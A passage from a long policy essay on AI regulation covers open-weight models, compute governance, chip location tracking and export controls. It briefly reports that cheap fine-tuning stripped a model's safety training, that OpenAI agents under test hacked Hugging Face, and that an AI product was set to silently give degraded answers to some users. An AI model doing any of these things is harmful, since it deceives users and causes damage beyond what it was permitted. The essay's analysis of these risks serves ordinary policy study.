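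### Legal routes short of an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption, though many would welcome official guidance. One points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and quotes the experts anonymously, but they include people who otherwise disagree about how strict antitrust law should be.

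Companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. These procedures often take months, according to Just Security. A business review letter doesn't prevent lawsuits by private parties or state attorneys general, and a company that loses a private case may owe three times the damages.

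The agencies could instead publish general guidance on when safety cooperation is acceptable. A standard-setting organization might also help, as one of the Chamber's experts suggests, but its membership would matter. The Frontier Model Forum, through which several large developers already share information, includes neither startups nor SpaceXAI. Rules written by the Forum would have the same weakness that critics see in Amodei's proposals.

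In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that offers narrower protection. It would let companies cooperate against threats such as foreign theft of their models. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating and prove that they had acted in good faith, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Schiff's office. Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal. Google supports the bill. It targets dangers such as distillation, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions, and it probably wouldn't protect a general slowdown.

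Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross defined danger thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Unlike a voluntary pact, a statute would also bind a company that preferred to keep racing. This largely answers the cartel claim, but who writes the rules would matter more, because the same companies would lobby over the thresholds.

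### If AI concentrates power anyway

Amodei's broadest reply to Baker is that AI tends to concentrate power whether or not governments regulate it. Models improve predictably as developers use more compute, so the companies with the most chips tend to have the best models. Publishing weights reduces this concentration somewhat, but people still need chips to run the models, so power shifts towards the owners of computing capacity, who are roughly the same companies and perhaps the hardware makers. Amodei therefore calls it a "false choice" to either concentrate AI through regulation or distribute it widely. He argues that the right rules could reduce the dangers of AI, limit the power of the leading companies and leave room for open-weight models.

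How far this tendency goes is uncertain. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that concentration did not seem to be a problem because at least five frontier developers kept overtaking one another, which he called "a blessing" (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). Still, frontier development split among five enormous companies is far from widely distributed.

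If Amodei is right about scale, this reply undermines the assumption that power would spread widely without government intervention. It doesn't refute any of the three claims, because rules can still make a concentrated industry more concentrated, and five companies can lobby or collude more easily than fifty.

Amodei's other general reply is that fair institutions can disperse power. This reply bears most directly on who writes the rules. He compares regulation to the courts, which may seem elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. The comparison works only if the regulator resembles a court. Judges have no stake in the cases they decide, they must hear both sides and give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. Anthropic's framework has some features of a court, such as fixed grounds for action and review by a judge. But defendants don't draft the law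 or pay the judge, and critics such as Karpf have good reason to insist on the same separation between AI companies and their regulators.

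## Restricting open-weight models, and the open-source and libertarian objections

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users and improve safeguards.

Removing a model's safeguards is cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which retraining a model on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid its safety training. The model was closed, but OpenAI let customers retrain it. OpenAI could screen the examples or stop offering the service, whereas nobody can do either for an open-weight model on a private machine.

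This loss of control also attracts users. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so its patients' records never leave the building. It can adapt the model to its work, and the developer can't alter or retire it. When the Commerce Department's order made Anthropic shut down Fable and Mythos in June 2026, customers had no say. The same order could not have switched off a downloaded model. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

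### Howard's case against restriction

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote an early case for openness in reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that proposed licensing. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, any more than a pen or a computer. The only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model from the public and offer a limited service, such as ChatGPT.
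2. Restriction won't contain the models. Weights are files, which thieves can steal and employees can leak. In 2023 a large company or a government could train its own model for about $100 million, and volunteers might pool their gaming computers to do the same.
3. Restriction therefore gives the powerful exclusive use. People with full access can study a model, retrain it and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else grows.
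4. Most people are not malicious. If everyone has the best models, society can defend itself, because far more people will look for threats than create them.
5. Governments should therefore regulate risky uses of AI and leave development alone.

The second and third premises seem to conflict, since a model that nobody can contain can't give anyone exclusive power. Howard answers that only some people would get the models. Rich organizations would train their own and criminals would steal copies, while law-abiding people without $100 million would have no access.

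In 2023 it was plausible that volunteers with gaming computers could get around a restriction by building their own frontier model. That is now unlikely, because a new one costs billions of dollars. But if the United States alone restricted open weights, the public would still get capable models from Chinese developers some months later, so the monopoly that Howard fears would need China's cooperation.

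Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a rule that covered only customers' uses would not have applied to them.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, gives a more recent example of exclusive control in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, then reversed it after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to adopt it.

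Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, and doesn't want openness regardless of the risks. The proposed remedy is a research commons with public and philanthropic money and enough compute for frontier research, so that scientists can do important work without joining a secretive company. Even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, as Konwinski admits, so it would be more a check on them than a replacement.

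*The Open-Weight Paradox* extends the argument to poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centers, and only 30 of those host the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, the choice is often between a small downloaded model and a foreign company's service. The paper predicts that restricting open weights would push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. Some of its evidence is weak. It cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned, but office workers' behavior is little guide to how terrorists would respond to a ban on open weights.

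### The libertarian argument

Howard trusts governments to regulate risky uses of AI. Libertarians are more skeptical, and their objections would apply even if restrictions kept the models perfectly contained.

One objection draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planner can collect the facts needed to run an economy, because they are scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, applied similar reasoning to new technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He would let people experiment by default and deal with most harms as they appear, because he thinks policies designed around worst-case outcomes also prevent the best outcomes.

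Hayek's point is a good reason to doubt any official's estimate of what would be lost by banning open weights, since nobody can list the uses that people would have found. But it gives little reason to doubt a test of whether a particular model can help make a particular virus, which a few specialists can carry out. Dealing with harms as they appear also assumes that people will come through the first one largely intact.

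The next objection is that the state is the most dangerous user of AI. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments had murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. The exact figure is disputable, but no private group has killed nearly as many. Caplan's fear of a totalitarian world government reflects the same distrust of the state. On this view, a rule that kept advanced AI from citizens but exempted armies and police would give the most likely killer an advantage over its victims.

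The history is hard to dismiss, but it is less clear how much open weights would help the victims. Open weights would help with private communication and independent research, for example, but they wouldn't make a citizen the equal of a government that can download the same model and run far more copies of it in its own data centers.

The last objection is that publishing software is speech. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, defended that idea in *Publishing Software as a Speech Act* (2000). The same year, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Phil Zimmermann had already acted on the idea in 1995, when he published the code of PGP, an encryption program, as a printed book while US rules restricted the export of encryption software.

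Weights are a harder case than code, as Mark and Scher's doubts suggest, though researchers do learn from studying them. Whatever the courts decide, enforcing a ban would mean removing files from websites and punishing people who repost them, which looks a lot like censorship.

### What an open model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging the danger of open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. A model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds none, even if its answers sound alarming. To apply the test, an analyst names a specific threat, then works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defenses cope. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions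 behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found too little research to measure the marginal risk for most threats. That was a fair criticism at the time, but measurements now exist for hacking. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

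The British and American government testers then examined Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

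K3 did worse when the testers asked it to turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so in about half of the 41 tasks. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it.

These results probably understate what an open model adds for a criminal, because the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which a criminal using the public versions would have to get around. Price also matters. In AISI's tests, one run against the network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model, so an attacker could make some 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

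The marginal-risk test has a weakness that didn't matter much in 2024, which is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn publish models that are each slightly more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully say that they added little risk, even if the combined increase is large. But banning a model that is no more capable than those already in circulation achieves almost nothing, and many proposals to restrict open models fail the test for that reason.

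### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Moonshot's Kimi K3 turned the argument about open weights into a political dispute. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by July 27.

On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had tried several times to restrict Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American users who lacked a license. The White House considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who worried about innovation blocked these plans, but some of them had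 since left, and K3 revived the idea. One anonymous source said leading AI companies or their allies had brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. Sacks publicly accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

Within days the administration took a narrower position. It backed open weights in general but accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

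Twenty-five organizations published an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models on July 24. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights spread access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that nobody can control weights after release, but still opposes prohibition. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

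The signatories had a good deal to gain from open-weight models. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, points out that they included chipmakers, cloud operators and venture funds, and that none sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia's customers need chips whichever model they run, and free models leave them more money for chips. Replit, which makes coding software, would rather have many model suppliers than two.

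OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first but did so over the weekend, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* put the total at 77. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250 names, including Amazon's. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publish weights, so signing it required little of OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models. Not everyone at OpenAI was enthusiastic, either. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports.

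Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. It published a reply on July 27 in which Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield companies like Anthropic from competition, but said it wouldn't stop terrorists, since they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

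Amodei's denial is credible, but the tests could still amount to a ban on some open models. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass because its developer blocks harmful requests and watches for misuse, while an open-weight model with the same ability might fail because users can remove the blocks. That result would be sensible if the danger is real, but it would give Anthropic an undeserved commercial advantage if the pass mark is too strict. Amodei leaves the matter to the test results, which depend on a pass mark that someone has to set.

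### Who can run the weights

Open weights distribute power less widely than the letter implies because, as Amodei told Baker, people still need chips to run them. K3's successor has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill almost 90 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot itself had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%.

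Still, dozens of companies can host the same open model, so a customer cut off by one can go to another, whereas only Anthropic and its partners can offer Claude. Open weights therefore weaken the model developer's power over users, even if they do little to reduce the power of chip owners. But they don't give users the means to train the next model, so users will get new open models only as long as a few companies choose to give away models that were very expensive to train.

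### A model that can help make a pathogen

Suppose a developer's new model can guide someone with a biology degree through making a virus that could start a pandemic, and good tests show it helps far more than a search engine or any existing model.

Howard's hope that society will defend itself is weakest for biological attacks, because a vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a software patch. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped Covid vaccines into use. He thinks such a defense would take several years even in the best case, while an attacker might need only widely available materials.

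Howard's other proposal is much better. If machines that print DNA are the weak point, governments can secure them, which is a big job but far smaller than policing every computer. This would also protect people against stolen and foreign models. But the machines have to be secure before the weights are public.

The libertarian objections lose some force too. The developer has the relevant knowledge in a test report, so it isn't scattered through the economy. Fear of the state remains reasonable, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. But a government with its own laboratories would gain little from a public release, while people without a government's resources would gain the most.

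The case for restriction also has a weakness, which a rough calculation can show. Suppose ten people in the world would try to use the model to start a pandemic, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, spread evenly over the five years until good defenses are ready. If the developer publishes the weights, the chance of a pandemic is about 9.6%. If every developer keeps such models on its own servers and blocks nine-tenths of the misuse, the chance falls to about 1%.

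But if only one developer holds back, and a rival publishes an equally capable model six months later, the chance is still 8.7%. The same delay would help much more if defenses were only a year away. With the same 1% chance concentrated in that year, the delay would lower the total to 5.4%.

One irreversible release could therefore undo everyone else's restraint, a nearly pure case of the unilateralist's curse. Amodei accepts that testing would be effective only if it were global and included even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because a pandemic would also threaten China. Without such an agreement, a national restriction would mostly gain a little time, and would be worth its drawbacks only if governments used that time to build defenses.

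### Between closed and open

Developers can choose options between secrecy and immediate publication. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a range of them, including staged release and access through a paid service. OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over about nine months while it watched for misuse. With a more dangerous model, a developer might let vetted researchers use the weights on secure machines before releasing them to the public, or instead of releasing them.

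Tiered access works only if the weights don't leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Tiered access also requires someone with the power to stop a wider release. K3 was available as a service for eleven days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. The British and American testers published their findings in that time, and Moonshot released the weights on schedule, under what *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls a restrictive license. Criminals will ignore such a license, though it can restrain cloud companies.

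Amodei favors another approach, which is to require tests only for models near the frontier. Moonshot follows a similar voluntary rule (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It doesn't want its open models to extend what AI can do in hacking, and says that Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This gives defenders some warning, but the limit rises as closed models improve. A fixed limit makes more sense for biology, because if closed models learned to give real help with pathogens, Moonshot's rule would allow an open model to do the same three months later.

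Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This has worked fairly well in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered such material out of the data for small models and found that the models kept their general abilities and resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

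Hacking is harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of K3.1 Pro's training and kept the general coding tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the source code and a short hint, and three attempts to take control of each program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

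| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the new version's gain over K3. A model that solves 81% of such tasks is still highly capable at hacking. The comparison with DeepSeek is more favorable to Moonshot. K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model, which anyone could already download, but the removal made it slightly weaker than that model. On this one test, its release therefore added little to what attackers already had.

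## Tracking chips, monitoring compute and checking customers' identity

Nobody can recall published weights, but training a frontier model, or running thousands of copies of one, still takes chips, and chips are much easier to control than files. Researchers call the use of this lever compute governance. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues give four reasons why it appeals to regulators:

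- Compute is detectable. A large training run needs thousands of chips and an enormous amount of electricity, so it is hard to hide.
- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, so a government can stop someone from getting one, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.
- It is countable. If 20,000 chips each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they need about 145 days to do 10^26.
- Few firms make it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

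Sastry and colleagues also warn that governments could use control of compute to invade people's privacy or entrench their own power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the rules regularly. The potential for abuse depends on the instrument. The table lists five, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Instrument | Data collected | Who holds it | What a hostile government could do |
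|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Developer, compute used, test results, security measures | A government agency | Learn which companies are ahead and put pressure on them before they launch |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Names, payment details, internet addresses, amount of computing | Cloud companies, which pass some of it to officials | Find out which critics or journalists rent computing, and have the provider drop them |
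| Chip registry | Serial number, owner and site of each advanced chip | An agency or the manufacturer | Confiscate chips, or take them for a project of its own |
| Location verification | Regular signals from each chip | The operator or manufacturer, and government auditors | Map another country's data centers for sabotage or attack |
| Remote limits or shutdown | Usage data, and sometimes a permission that expires | Whoever has the keys | Switch off an opponent's computers |

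The first four give officials information, but officials still need help from a court, the police or a company to act on it, and any of these might refuse. Remote shutdown removes that protection because officials can act without their help.

### Training reports and identity checks

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. They also had to report any computing cluster that could do 10^20 operations a second, fast enough in theory to reach the 10^26 threshold in under 12 days. The EU still requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 operations.

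A reporting rule does little about developers that don't report, and to find them officials would need help from the cloud companies that rent out chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and tell the government when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on two executive orders, Trump's from 2021 on foreign hackers and Biden's from 2023 on AI. The department had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That removed the basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks, which rested on the 2021 order.

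Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that since November 19, 2026, data centers abroad have needed a US license to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, a unit from export law. Nvidia's H200 chip has about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. At the speed assumed above, these would do about 10^25 operations in a year, a tenth of the old American reporting threshold. A data center also can't tell which customers are Chinese without checking all of them, so the rule will lead to identity checks on many companies that are far from the frontier of AI.

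Nvidia has gone further on its own. It makes "neoclouds", the cloud companies that rent out its chips, disclose their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal cites. It can also take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. No legislature voted for this, and a neocloud can hardly refuse while demand for chips exceeds supply. A government that wanted to know who uses AI chips might not need to build its own database if it could demand Nvidia's records.

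### Where is the chip?

A chip registry would record each chip's owner and each later sale, much like a vehicle registry. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international one. Such records would expose careless smugglers, but someone could still move a chip without reporting it. Confirming where a chip is therefore requires either a site inspection or a way to verify location built into the chip.

Signals take time to travel, so a chip's response time limits how far away it can be. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a chip a request and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. Each additional millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 km to the maximum distance.

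A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip licensed for use in Malaysia isn't in China by timing its response. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A chip that responds in 10 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen or anywhere else in China. It might be in the wrong building in Malaysia, but that matters much less to an American export official.

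A quick answer is good evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow one proves little because cables bend and equipment adds delay, so a chip at its approved site may look thousands of kilometers away if its connection is poor. Relaying the question to a smuggled chip and back adds more delay, so to cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and leave another device at the approved site to answer with it. This is difficult, though Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) mentions a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location.

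Voltgrid News also cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That corresponds to a timing error of a third of a millisecond. The method can tell Malaysia from China, but it cannot distinguish two data centers in the same city or close together on opposite sides of a border.

The method also can't reveal who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the location check would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia. Checking locations therefore creates a reason to check customers' identities as well.

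### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

In May 2025 eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies such as Nvidia build location verification into AI chips before exporting them. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the bill as a response to reports that smugglers were taking restricted chips to China.

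The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It lists several acceptable methods, including periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after the law passed to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator may have time to prepare. Surprise inspections would catch more smuggling, but they would also give inspectors more discretion.

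The industry has disagreed about whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't answer the magazine's questions.

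The bill is now close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

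The committee's text covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would give the American government a good deal of information about other countries' data centers but no new data about chips in the United States.

On November 30, before the vote, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional since 2025. The software lets operators prove the identity and location of their chips, and the Commerce Department uses the records in its audits (Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). It estimates location partly from signal delay and partly from data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

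Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia hasn't said what share of its chips that is or when the requirement starts. Only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, which don't include the H200, can provide the signed reports that the software relies on. Nvidia also hasn't said whether the Commerce Department will get the data outside audits. That omission matters most for abuse, because an official with a live map of the chips would learn far more than an auditor who asks about one suspicious shipment.

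### Kill switches

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, originally wanted to go further. Before the 2025 bill, he told Reuters that regulators should also stop chips from booting up without a proper export license. This would make a smuggled chip useless, whereas location verification only lets officials detect that it is missing.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft Chip Security Act prohibits any feature that could disable a chip without due process. The draft leaves slowing down unauthorized chips, and reporting in more detail on how customers use chips, to a later study. It doesn't mandate these features, but they are the ones critics fear most.

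On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and experts who had reportedly described Nvidia's location and shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered a few days later in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). He argued that a built-in kill switch is a flaw that hackers will eventually find, and that it would damage trust in American technology. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to listen in. Researchers found weaknesses in the chip, and the project failed.

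The objection is strong, because someone who stole the keys to a universal kill switch could shut down hospitals, banks and power companies along with AI laboratories. Even without a theft, if the switch can single out one customer, officials could use it to punish that customer without persuading anyone else to help. Buterin's plan avoids this by only allowing all industrial AI chips to be shut down at once, but a mistake or a theft would then do far more damage. Nvidia also has a commercial interest here, because foreign buyers will hesitate to pay for chips that the US government can turn off.

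Reber distinguished kill switches from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence was optional software of this kind until Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds. Proving a chip's location is still very different from disabling it, and there is no sign that the software can do both. But if Nvidia can require customers to install this program, it can also require them to install later versions, which could do more. Some designs would use cryptography to let a chip prove a single fact and disclose nothing else, which would at least make any added functions easier to notice.

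### Falling compute needs

Monitoring may also have to cover more people, even if it never becomes more intrusive, because training gets cheaper. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses estimates that better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective every year, and that better hardware provides 1.4 times as much compute per dollar. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP will take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five years.

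The table converts this into dollars, assuming the chip speed used earlier and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The third column gives the cost of matching the capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column gives the cost of using 10^26 FLOP, which falls only because hardware improves.

| Years from now | Compute for today's capability | Cost of today's capability | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
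|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million | $140 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $8 million | $71 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.9 million | $51 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $110,000 | $26 million |

These trends may not last. The estimates mostly describe models that learn to predict human text, and *Meek Models* leaves open whether its conclusions hold for models that learn from trial and error or from data generated by other models. Developers also get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute. Still, even if the compute needed only halved each year, it would fall by a factor of 32 in five years.

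Developers can also spread a training run across many sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain that newer methods let groups of chips exchange data much less often, so they no longer need to be in one building. To avoid a 10^26 threshold, a developer could rent from 20 cloud companies, each of which would see only 5 × 10^24. This resembles what banks call structuring, in which a customer splits a large cash deposit into several small ones.

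To catch this, cloud companies would have to share information about their customers, but a shared database would be much more useful to a hostile government than 20 separate ones. Kryś and colleagues think identity checks are developing too slowly to deal with the problem. They also think volunteers around the world could train models together, which would be harder to regulate because nobody would be in charge to shut the work down. But such projects have so far produced fairly small models, and large companies can use the same methods on far more chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect compute, and export controls on it, to stay important.

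A fixed compute threshold would gradually cover more people as hardware gets cheaper, much as inflation has widened the reach of American bank reporting rules. Banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that was worth more than $70,000 in today's money. Congress has never adjusted the limit for inflation, so surveillance has widened without a vote. In fiscal 2023, banks and other businesses filed about 20.8 million reports.

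### How long would a threshold cover only a few firms?

Supporters of compute monitoring reply that a high threshold affects only a handful of very rich companies, which can afford the paperwork and have little claim to anonymity. This is largely true of a 10^26 FLOP threshold today. On the table's assumptions, nobody with a budget of $10 million could exceed it for almost eight years. But in less than two years, $10 million would be enough to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today, and in about three and a half years, $1 million would be enough. A fixed threshold can apply to only a few companies for most of a decade, but it would probably cover a particular dangerous capability for only two or three years.

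Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, doubt that compute is a good measure of danger even now. They point out that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Any compute threshold low enough to cover those systems would also cover ordinary computers. They would rather test what systems can do, and they argue that rules based on compute give the companies that own the most compute too much influence over policy.

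They are right about military systems of that kind, but a regulator still has to choose which of the many other models to test. Compute is one of the few things it can measure before a model exists, so a compute threshold is useful for deciding which new models to examine, even if it is a poor basis for banning any.

To examine new capabilities when they first appear, the agency can raise the threshold as the frontier advances and keep covering about half a dozen companies. It would then have to accept that older capabilities will spread, and rely on defenses such as secure DNA-printing machines. To prevent anyone from ever training a model that can help make a pathogen, the agency would have to lower the threshold by about two-thirds every year. Within five years it would have to monitor anyone with about $110,000 to spend on computing, including most universities and many small businesses.

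## Export controls and the division of AI capability among nations

Governments want to track chips mainly to enforce export controls. American controls cover chips and chipmaking machines, and have at times also covered model weights and the renting of chips over the internet.

An exporter first works out whether the product, the buyer or the intended use falls under the rules. If so, it must ask the Commerce Department for a license, and Commerce can consult the State, Defense and Energy departments. The published policy for each destination may be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, and officials can attach conditions to a license. The United States also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology under the Foreign Direct Product Rule. It can therefore forbid a Taiwanese factory to make advanced chips for a Chinese company.

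### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

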